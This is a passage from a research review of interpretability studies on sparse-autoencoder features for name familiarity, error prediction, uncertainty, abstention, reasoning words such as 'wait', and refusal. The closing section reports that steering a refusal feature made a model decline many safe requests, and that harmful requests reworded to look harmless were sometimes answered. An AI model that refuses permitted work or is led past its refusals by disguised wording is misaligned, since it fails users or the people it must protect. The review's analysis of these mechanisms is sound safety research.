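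Che and Li also swapped feature values within 148 matched pairs of questions, each with one question about a known name and one about an unknown name. The model gave no real answer 27.7 percentage points more often for the unknown names. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown-name question to its known-name partner reproduced only 12% of that gap, and copying it the other way removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

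By contrast, swapping the subject–verb agreement features from Marks and colleagues in the same way reproduced about 95% of the gap between singular and plural. This comparison gives grammar an advantage, because the agreement swap used 147 features at six layers rather than one feature at one layer.

A single direction, the difference in means between unknown and known names, is a fairer comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the value along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap, but the reverse swap removed only 7%. In Gemma, the first swap reproduced 27% and the reverse swap removed 61%. Both models seem to have a representation of name familiarity that can affect their replies, but much of that information lies outside the published features.

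There is some evidence that the unknown-entity direction does contribute to refusals. When Ferrando and colleagues altered Gemma's weights so that no part of the model could write to this direction, refusals fell sharply. That change affects every layer and token, whereas Che and Li changed only one token at one layer, so their test may miss a use that is spread across several places. Che and Li found such a case with a direction for refusing instructions. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. However, Ferrando and colleagues used random features as a control for steering, not for the change to the weights, so it is unclear how specific the drop in refusals was to the unknown-entity direction.

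### A replication on a larger model

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for a linear probe and 0.86 for difference in means. In the abstract, Vicentino calls the feature and the probe statistically indistinguishable because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.73 to 0.90 and 0.82 to 0.94). These intervals are too wide to rule out a real advantage for the probe.

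Steering that one feature didn't make the model any better at refusing when it should. Ablating 200 features together had a large effect, four to eight standard deviations beyond that of ablating 200 random ones. This would normally count as strong evidence that the features control when the model declines to answer. But Vicentino also had Claude check the answers about known names:

| Answers about known names | Before ablation | After ablation |
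|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The ablation made the model invent more answers and eliminated the few correct ones. A random control couldn't have revealed this, because it shows only that the chosen features matter more than others, not that ablating them improves the answers. Only 8% of answers were correct before the ablation, which is odd because the model supposedly knew these names. The questions may have been much harder than those used to classify the names, in which case the result is weak evidence about easier questions.

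### Features that predict wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict mistakes. They excluded refusals and compared feature activations just before correct answers with those just before wrong ones. One feature, which they called the "unknown" feature, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It is separate from the entity features above because this experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B.

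On ordinary text, however, the feature is most active where a writer reports that a fact is unknown or undisclosed. Its top-activating examples concern outside events and products rather than the model's own knowledge. They include a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", an injured man whose condition police had not disclosed, and a card game whose platforms had not been announced.

One possible explanation is that the model uses the same direction for facts missing from a news story and facts it can't recall. Another is that the feature responds to obscure subjects, which tend to produce wrong answers. To tell these apart, one could compare questions about the same name that the model gets right with ones it gets wrong. If the feature were more active before the wrong answers, the obscurity of the name couldn't explain the difference.

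How a question is presented can also explain why a feature appears to track errors. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied two small Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets, using several prompt templates and answer orders. Classifiers using up to 1,000 features at the last prompt token predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. Features explained 28.5% of the variance in output entropy, but 11.7% of the variance in the signed margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival.

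The researchers then scored each feature on four possible confounds: the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or wording of the question. They discarded any feature in the top fifth on at least one score. After this and other filters, 2,205 of 81,304 candidates remained. They tested 55 of these by ablating them, setting them to their average value, or turning them up.

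Changing one selected feature at a time on the question or answer options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. This advantage is statistically clear but of little use, because changing the selected features corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong. Their effects also often changed direction when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features shifted the model's preferences less than random ones did.

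In an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing error detector built from features, about 95% of the features it relied on failed the confound test. This figure overstates the problem, because about 59% of features would fail by chance if the four scores were unrelated. Still, most of the detector's features depend on the question or its presentation more than a typical feature does.

### Uncertain answers and wrong answers

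Whether the same features track spread-out probabilities and wrong answers was the question behind the experiments of Patel and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B about 7,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The quarter of questions with the lowest output entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They left out the middle half, which gave them four groups:

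| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

A feature that is more active in C than in A tracks uncertainty among correct answers. One that is more active in B than in A tracks errors among confident answers. The researchers sorted features by which of these differences was statistically significant, and called a feature "confounded" if both were. They then repeated the sorting with a single cut at the median entropy, which brings the middle half back in:

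| Feature group | Llama features | Same group after median split | Gemma features | Same group after median split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 38.7% | 7,766 | 61.1% |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 7.5% | 3,778 | 16.4% |
| Confounded | 102 | 90.2% | 934 | 63.1% |

The incorrectness group is very unstable. Most of its features became confounded under the median split, so they weren't specific to errors. The group's definition makes this likely, because it includes features whose link with uncertainty isn't statistically significant, which can happen when the link is weak or there are too few questions to detect it.

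Some features may be in the group by chance. The researchers counted a difference as significant at p < 0.05 and acknowledge that they tested thousands of features without formally correcting for multiple tests. They kept only features that were more active in the uncertain or wrong group, so with a two-sided test, about 2.5% of unrelated features would pass each comparison. If they tested 10,000 unrelated features in Llama, about 250 would seem to track errors, close to the 255 in the incorrectness group. Chance is a less likely explanation for the confounded group because its features had to pass both comparisons, although these share group A and so aren't fully independent.

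Next, the researchers ablated features one at a time. Of the 137 incorrectness features they tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. Patel and colleagues conclude that the model has features that reliably track its errors but don't affect its answers. One would expect the same result if many of the features had no real connection with errors.

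Ablating uncertainty features sometimes lowered accuracy substantially, by 10.2 points for one feature in Llama's last layer. The paper calls the whole group essential, but 63 of the 160 features tested passed a screen that excluded any whose ablation lowered accuracy. Ablating those 63 together barely changed accuracy, though it lowered entropy by 0.38. The model converts the last layer's residual stream into answer probabilities, so a feature there may track entropy because it helps produce those probabilities, as the dense entropy features described earlier do, rather than because it represents a judgement about them.

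For the confounded group, the researchers kept the 55 Llama features whose individual ablation lowered entropy without lowering accuracy, and ablated them together on about 7,000 new questions:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Random features, screened in the same way | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| 55 confounded features | 63.01% | 0.205 |

Because these questions weren't used to choose the features, the lack of correction for multiple tests doesn't undermine this result. Accuracy also rose slightly on two other benchmarks and in Gemma. But the improvement depended on the screening. When the researchers required only lower entropy, 86 features qualified, and ablating them reduced accuracy by 10.8 points.

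The fall in entropy isn't clearly an improvement either. With four options, an average entropy of 0.824 nats means the model's average confidence in its chosen answer is at most 76%, while an average of 0.205 means it is at least 85%. The ablation therefore made the model much more confident, though it was still wrong on 37% of questions.

### What abstaining gains

Confounded features can also help to decide which questions to leave unanswered. As mentioned earlier, three of them from one middle layer predict whether Llama-3.1-8B is right with an AUROC of about 0.79. Patel and colleagues built a classifier from these three and let the model answer only if its estimated chance of being right was high enough. They compared this with adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. These are their results, scaled to 1,000 questions and rounded:

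| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |
| Let the model choose "I don't know" | 912 | 581 | 331 |
| Answer if the classifier gives at least 30% | 896 | 591 | 305 |
| Answer if the classifier gives at least 60% | 530 | 429 | 101 |

The strictest rule raises accuracy from 62% to 81%, but only on the questions that the model still answers. It prevents 279 wrong answers and 191 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and an unanswered question earns zero, the rule raises the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.7 points.

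The model's own "I don't know" option did much worse than the strictest rule mostly because the model rarely chose it. Compared with the 30% rule, which leaves a similar number of questions unanswered, it still gave 10 fewer right answers and 26 more wrong ones. This suggests that Llama doesn't make full use of the information it has about its likely errors. However, the classifier had an advantage because the researchers trained it on about 7,000 questions with known answers.

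Output entropy predicted correctness slightly better than the three features, with an AUROC of 0.805. A rule based on entropy would therefore probably have worked about as well without requiring an autoencoder. The features' main advantage is that they are available at layer 18, before the model has finished processing the question.

### Confidence spread over many features

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how much a single feature can reveal about whether an answer is correct. They gave each model both correct and incorrect answers to read from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Their results therefore concern whether a model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, not whether it would have given the incorrect answers itself.

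Of the 24,576 features tested at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, 307 were significantly correlated with correctness after correcting for multiple tests. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single feature explained more than 6% of the variance, while linear probes explained over 35%. A probe can explain more than any single feature by combining many weak signals. For example, ten uncorrelated features that each had a correlation of 0.2 with correctness would explain 4% of the variance individually and 40% together.

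The features associated with wrong answers mostly concerned hedging and abstract concepts, while those associated with right answers concerned names, numbers and specific facts. These features describe the text, and a vague answer can be false without the model representing it as false. The experiment also covered only one small model, at a layer where correctness was harder to detect than at the end of the network, so it is weak evidence about features in current models.

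Cho and colleagues also found that, across 11 models, probes worked best when restricted to two to eight dimensions. This doesn't conflict with the result for GPT-2, because one direction in the residual stream can be a combination of hundreds of feature directions. The model's representation of correctness may therefore be quite simple even if no single feature for it can be found.

Other evidence suggests that information about errors is spread widely across features. The adapted HalluSAE detector, which used 100 features chosen for their effect on the answer, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775. Nourbakhsh and colleagues got 0.761 with 100 randomly chosen active features. If random features do nearly as well, a particular feature's ability to predict errors is weak evidence of what it represents.

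Relationships between features have not yet predicted correct answers better than the model's token probabilities. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) scored each question by how strongly the directions of its active features oppose one another. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, this score predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token. A related measure, based on which features tend not to be active together, differed between high-entropy and low-entropy questions. The difference was clearest at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so it may partly reflect how the questions were worded.

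A model's internal activity is most useful for detecting errors when the model is confident and wrong. Cho and colleagues compared an internal measure with the probability that Qwen2-7B gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. On TruthfulQA, the internal measure had an AUROC of 0.93, while the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. On three ordinary question sets, both scored above 0.9. Output entropy would also miss many of the TruthfulQA errors, because the model repeats misconceptions confidently.

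But the internal measure didn't transfer well. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters. A direction or feature found on one dataset may therefore track mainly what makes an answer false in that dataset.

### Uncertainty directions that carry over between tasks

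Stronger evidence that models use their own uncertainty comes from directions in the residual stream found without a sparse autoencoder. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identifies directions that track how spread out the model's answer scores are on factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions also tracked the model's stated confidence and whether it delegated a question instead of answering it, and they carried over to other datasets.

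This is the kind of evidence needed to claim that a direction represents a state of the model. The directions came from a measurement of the model, and they still worked when the task and the reply format changed. A detector for hedging words or one prompt format probably wouldn't do that. Steering along the directions changed how often the model delegated. Ablating them had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model probably has other ways to make the same decision.

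Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the decision to abstain. They asked four models 1,000 four-option questions and recorded each model's confidence in its answers. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to choose when no answer seemed clearly correct. Confidence in the first round strongly predicted abstention in the second, with effects about ten times as large as those of other factors, such as the question's difficulty or subject. Because the first round offered no way to abstain, the confidence measure couldn't simply reflect a preference for abstaining.

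Models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would abstain, even after accounting for their answer probabilities. However, it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

For the causal test, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its average activity on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones. The model abstained less when steered toward high confidence and more when steered toward low confidence. The added vectors were at most 6% as long as the residual stream vector, far shorter than those Ferrando and colleagues used, so the result is less likely to come from pushing the model into an unnatural state.

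The steering direction may partly encode a preference for the fifth option, abstaining, because of how Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions. They defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the probability of the best real answer and the probability of abstaining. The model gave abstaining an average probability of 27% in the low-confidence group and 12% in the high-confidence group. Adding or subtracting a preference for abstaining would change how often the model abstains, even if its confidence in its answer stayed the same. Kumaran and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from moving probability between abstaining and the real answers, but a direct push towards abstaining would also do that. Building the direction from the first round, which had no fifth option, would be a cleaner test.

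## Reasoning and self-correction features

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They often stop partway through, write something like "Wait, let me check that", and go back over an earlier step. Feature labels such as "reflection", "backtracking" and "double-checking" count as meta-cognitive because they describe what the model is doing with its own earlier work.

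If a model writes "17 × 6 = 92. Wait, it's 102," a feature that is active on "Wait" could equally well represent self-correction or just the word "wait". A self-correction feature should also be active when the model replaces 92 with 102 without any such word, and inactive when a character in a story waits for a bus. It should also predict what the model does next. A model can write "let me double-check" and then repeat its answer without checking, so the best measurement would be whether the model revises a step. Neither of the two main studies of these features measured that.

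### Choosing features by reasoning words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that such features exist. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the chains of thought of its larger model R1. They looked for words much more frequent in R1's chains of thought than in reference solutions to the same problems, removed most words common in books, and chose ten: "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "perhaps", "alternatively", "however", "therefore", "but", "another" and "let me".

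They then scored all 65,536 features of an autoencoder at layer 19 with a measure they call ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = R_i\,H_i^{0.7} - N_i$$

$R_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after. $N_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 to 1. A feature active near only one of the words has an $H_i$ of 0, so it can't score above zero. If a feature is equally active near two of them, its $H_i$ is 0.30 and 43% of its $R_i$ counts toward the score. The score excludes a feature that detects only "wait", but it can still include one that detects hesitant wording in general.

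About 200 features passed the cut-off. The researchers read the text that activated each feature and the tokens it promotes, and kept 46 that seemed to show uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The selection method ensured that all 46 are active around reasoning words, so other evidence is needed to show that they do more than respond to those words.

### Steering and benchmark scores

Galichin and colleagues steered the model with each of the 46 features, adding twice the feature's highest natural activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. The researchers then tested the nine best features, and one that shortened the model's answers, on three benchmarks. The model answered each question four times and the most common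 answer counted. These are some of the results, with the average length of the chain of thought, in thousands of tokens, in brackets:

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
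| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The largest gain in accuracy and the largest increase in length came from different features. Feature 61104, which the researchers associate with uncertainty, raised accuracy on AIME the most but made the chains of thought slightly shorter, so the gain is hard to attribute to more double-checking.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% is four more correct answers. The best gain on MATH-500 is 11 more correct answers out of 500, and the researchers had used MATH-500 to choose which features to test.

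The only comparison was with no steering. This is a bigger problem here than usual because Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that adding random noise to the same model's activity made it write "wait" more often, while the text seemed to stay coherent. Without a random control, some of the extra reflection could be a general effect of disturbing the model's activity.

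Longer chains of thought are weak evidence of better reasoning. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) steered the same model with four features that affect the probability of "wait". On 100 MATH-500 problems, steering made the median answer 21–45% longer, depending on the feature. Accuracy was 81% without steering. It stayed between 79% and 84% with three of the features but fell to 61% with the fourth, which lengthened answers most.

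### Do the features come from reasoning training?

If these features belong to reasoning, they should be missing from a model that has had no reasoning training. Galichin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary text. They then continued its training on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both, and checked whether any feature pointed in nearly the same direction as each of the 46 (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7):

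| What the autoencoder was trained on | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The 4% is the study's best evidence that the features are more than word detectors, because a simple detector for "wait" and "perhaps" should appear when the base model reads text full of those words. However, a base-model feature could respond to the same words and still point in a different direction. The method also missed 40–49% of the features in the last row, where all of them should have been present, so it can't establish that a feature is absent.

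Ward and colleagues found a direction related to backtracking in the base model's activations. They gave the base model reasoning text, recorded its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the text backtracked, and subtracted the overall average to get the direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model didn't. The direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the corresponding direction from the reasoning model.

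So reasoning training seems to have given an existing direction a new effect on the output, at least in part. This makes it less likely that the model learned everything about backtracking from scratch, but it doesn't contradict the results on the 46 features, which come from a different layer and method.

### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to prove such labels wrong. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

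- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It is not active on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 chains of thought and 1,000 passages of general text, mostly from the web, and cut each to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of the standard deviation:

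$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, its $d$ is 0.8, conventionally a large effect. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Like any contrastive method, this method picks up whatever differs between the two sets, including layout and subject.

The researchers repeated this in 22 configurations. Fourteen pair each of seven model layers with each of two sets of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. The rest cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features. The candidates were only modest detectors. In one configuration, the 100 features with the best AUROC averaged 0.667.

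### Token injection

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They might add three such tokens at the start, scatter them through the passage, or insert a sequence of two or three. If the feature tracks reasoning, these insertions shouldn't activate it much, because adding a word like "wait" to a recipe doesn't add any reasoning.

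They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect. These are the totals for the 14 main configurations, which count a feature again each time it was a candidate:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
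| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 364 (26%) |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each of these configurations showed at least a small effect. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. A small effect means only that the average activation rose by a fifth to a half of a standard deviation, so saying that all these features simply detect tokens would be an exaggeration. Large effects are much stronger evidence of token detection, and 23% to 66% of the candidates in each main configuration showed them.

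Inserted tokens may also activate a feature less than real reasoning does. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidate features' median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 with the inserted tokens and 144 on reasoning text, so the tokens closed about a third of the gap. They closed nearly all of the gap in average activation, which was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with the inserted tokens and 558 on reasoning text.

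### Counterexamples and feature 791

Features that barely responded to inserted tokens might still respond to longer phrases or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each of these features detects and then write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was text without reasoning that should still activate the feature, and it succeeded if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, and it succeeded if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each kind.

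The researchers tested 248 of the 364 remaining candidates in the main configurations, and another 126 in the others. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature.

Feature 791, from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, is a typical case. The texts that activate it most strongly include an addition problem about Olivia, who has 7 marbles and finds 2 more. Gemini's explanation was that the feature responds to the comma after an opening such as "First", when "I need to" or "I must" comes next. To test this, Gemini wrote a passage that starts with a promise of a comprehensive answer and then turns to "the existential dread of a melted snowman". The feature was strongly active on this passage, and was also active on one with a question about whether we are all butterflies dreaming.

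Gemini then rewrote the marble problem without the phrase "First, I need to". The new version still adds the 2 marbles Olivia found to her original 7, but feature 791 barely activated on it. A reasonable label for the feature would be "opening of a first-person plan" rather than "reasoning". Token injection probably missed the feature's dependence on this phrase because the phrase is longer than the sequences it inserted.

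### Why sparsity might favour "wait"

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. They suppose that the model's activity during reasoning has a fixed part, which is the same every time and which they interpret as a cue such as "wait", and a varied part, which differs with the wording and the steps taken. The varied part is spread at random over many directions. With an L1 penalty and perpendicular decoder directions, the best activation for direction $i$ has the size

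$$|z_i| = \max\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

where $x_i$ is how far the activity extends in that direction. Every direction loses the same amount, $\lambda/2$, so the penalty removes small components entirely and only trims large ones.

With $\lambda = 1$, a cue of length 3 keeps an activation of 2.5, as "bridge" did in the toy model at the start. Suppose the varied part also has a length of about 3 but is spread over 100 directions. A typical component is then about 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, so most activations are zero. On average, only about 3% of the varied part's squared length survives, compared with 69% for the cue. The theorem shows that the surviving share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for TopK autoencoders, which can keep only a few of the directions.

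The researchers describe the model as simplified and use it to motivate their experiments. It assumes an ideal set of directions instead of modeling how an autoencoder learns them. The proofs also don't cover JumpReLU, which most of the tested autoencoders use.

A more important assumption, which the mathematics does not require, is that the fixed part is a word. If models had a stable internal signal for "the last step was wrong", it would also lie in one direction, and by the same argument an autoencoder should keep it. The theorem explains why autoencoders favor whatever is constant across examples of reasoning, but only experiments can show whether that is a word or an internal state.

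### Are the criteria too strict?

A useful feature could fail these tests. Gemini had up to 50 attempts to write paraphrases that don't activate the feature, and three such paraphrases were enough for the feature to fail. A feature that stays active on 90% of paraphrases would be expected to be inactive on about five of the 50. Ma and colleagues didn't test features with well-supported labels, such as ones for code errors, so it is unclear how many of those would pass. But Gemini rarely needed so many attempts. Of the features with a reported number of rounds, 75% took one or two, which suggests that most were often inactive on paraphrases.

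Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One "non-reasoning" text describes someone working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is simple practical reasoning. Some paraphrases drop the thinking and keep only the conclusions, so a reasoning feature should be less active on them. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdicts.

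The study provides less evidence about self-correction than about reasoning in general, because a 64-token text has little room for a mistake and its correction, and many of the features track how an answer opens. Two of the 14 main configurations used the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues, but with candidates selected by Cohen's $d$ instead of ReasonScore. It is unknown how many of the 46 features were among those candidates, so the study casts doubt on the labels of the 46 but does not directly refute them.

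Reasoning might also be represented by many features together, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an autoencoder that encodes whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. A small classifier that uses its features together predicts whether a step is correct, with accuracy at least 10% better than always guessing the more common answer. This result could hold even if no single feature deserved the label "reasoning", so it doesn't support the labels on individual features.

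### Can a word cause reflection?

A feature that only promotes the word "wait" could still make a model reflect. The model's output becomes part of its input, and in its training data "Wait" usually comes before a second look at the problem, so a check is a likely continuation once the word is written. Galichin and colleagues tested this kind of word by preventing the model from writing any of ten of them. Its AIME accuracy, measured on single answers, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, compared with an average of 48.6% when they banned ten random words instead. The ten words therefore affect the model's accuracy, although banning "but" and "therefore" also makes it harder to write a normal argument.

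A claim about how one of these features affects output, such as "makes the model double-check", can therefore be true even if the claim about the model's state is false. Ma and colleagues accept this and argue that a change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that the feature represents reflection.

Their steering study also provides little evidence about whether the features are involved in reasoning, because it tested only three features at one strength, without a random control. They steered Gemma 3 12B with its three highest-ranked features at one layer, using the same strength as the earlier study. AIME accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. GPQA Diamond accuracy was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. In the abstract, they describe these changes as minimal, but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing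 among four options. The steering probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer.

Other interventions suggest that the word "wait" and the behaviour are partly separate. Troitskii and colleagues used a crosscoder to find the 50 features that most raise the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lower it. Steering with the first group often produced only "wait wait wait". Some features in the second group made the model start again from the beginning, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer. A search for only the features that promote "wait" would have missed these. The examples come from a single prompt, about finding three primes that add up to 100, and some of the steered text is repetitive.

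More reflective wording can also be a sign of damage. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed one of the three most active features in a similar model's chain of thought. The model's text became longer and more repetitive, with more phrases about checking its own work. Suppressing any of the three also damaged the formatting of its mathematics. Someone who counted only the reflective phrases might have concluded that the feature normally reduces reflection.

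The direction that Ward and colleagues found in the base model is better evidence that backtracking has a cause beyond the word itself. It doesn't directly promote "wait" or "but", and it had a much larger effect on backtracking than random noise did. But it is a poor detector of backtracking, because it is present in much of the model's ordinary activity, sometimes without any backtracking, and is sometimes absent when the model backtracks. The researchers suspect that several such directions together trigger backtracking.

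## Refusal and self-description features

A chat model that declines a harmful request usually writes something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." At least three kinds of feature could be active when this happens, and any of them might get the label "refusal":

- A harm feature responds to harmful content in the request.
- A pre-refusal feature becomes active at the end of the request, before the model has written anything, if the model is about to decline.
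- A refusal-wording feature responds to phrases like "I'm sorry, but", whoever wrote them.

In most data these are hard to separate, because harmful requests, refusals and stock phrases nearly always occur together. To tell the features apart, researchers need cases where they don't:

| Test case | Harm feature | Pre-refusal feature | Refusal-wording feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers a harmful request | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
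| The model declines "How can I kill a Python process?" | Inactive | Active | Active once the reply starts |
| The model summarises a letter declining an invitation | Inactive | Inactive | Active on the letter |
| The model declines a harmful request in unusual words | Active | Active | Inactive |

Only the pre-refusal feature would justify a label about the model's own state.

### Raising refusals with one feature

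In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use a refusal feature for safety. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They then gave the model one request that it refused, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of the reply. Finally, they held candidate features at a high value, one at a time, and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe requests.

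These are some of their results. The requests come from WildGuard, a safety benchmark, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems:

| Setting | Unsafe requests declined | Safe requests declined | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Instruction to consider safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
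| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, refusals rose by 38 percentage points on unsafe requests and by 62 on safe ones. It is therefore fair to say that the feature makes the model decline requests, but nothing in these results suggests that it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. The search began with the text of a refusal, so it could easily have found a feature for the wording of refusals.

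O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's exam answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Steering with an unrelated feature, which made the model write about Western philosophy, did similar or greater damage. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from strong steering in general rather than from the refusal feature in particular.

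### Separating harm from refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to find harm features and refusal features separately in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. For each category, they used a gradient-based estimate to list the 20 features that most affected whether the reply began with "I", as refusals often do. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. The researchers called these refusal features and treated the rest as harm features.

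This rule is indirect, since a feature for danger in general could also appear on every list. But two other results support the division. The refusal features were most active on the markers that end the user's message, just before the reply. And when the researchers suppressed the harm features, the activity of the refusal features fell by about half (48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama), while suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Detecting harm seems to be an earlier step that helps activate the refusal features.

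The best evidence that the refusal features track behavior comes from harmful requests worded to look harmless. The models answered some of these and declined others. Yeo and colleagues compared feature activity on each request with activity on a plainly harmful version that the model declined:

| Model | Reply to the disguised request | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
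| Gemma 2 2B | Answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Declined | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Declined | 10% | 5% |

When Llama answered instead of refusing, its harm features stayed almost as active, while its refusal features became much less active. This is roughly what one would expect if the first group detects harm and the second signals an upcoming refusal. The separation is less clear in Gemma, perhaps because rewording a request removes the words that its harm features respond to. All of these requests were harmful, so the comparison doesn't show whether the refusal features are also active when a model wrongly declines a harmless request.

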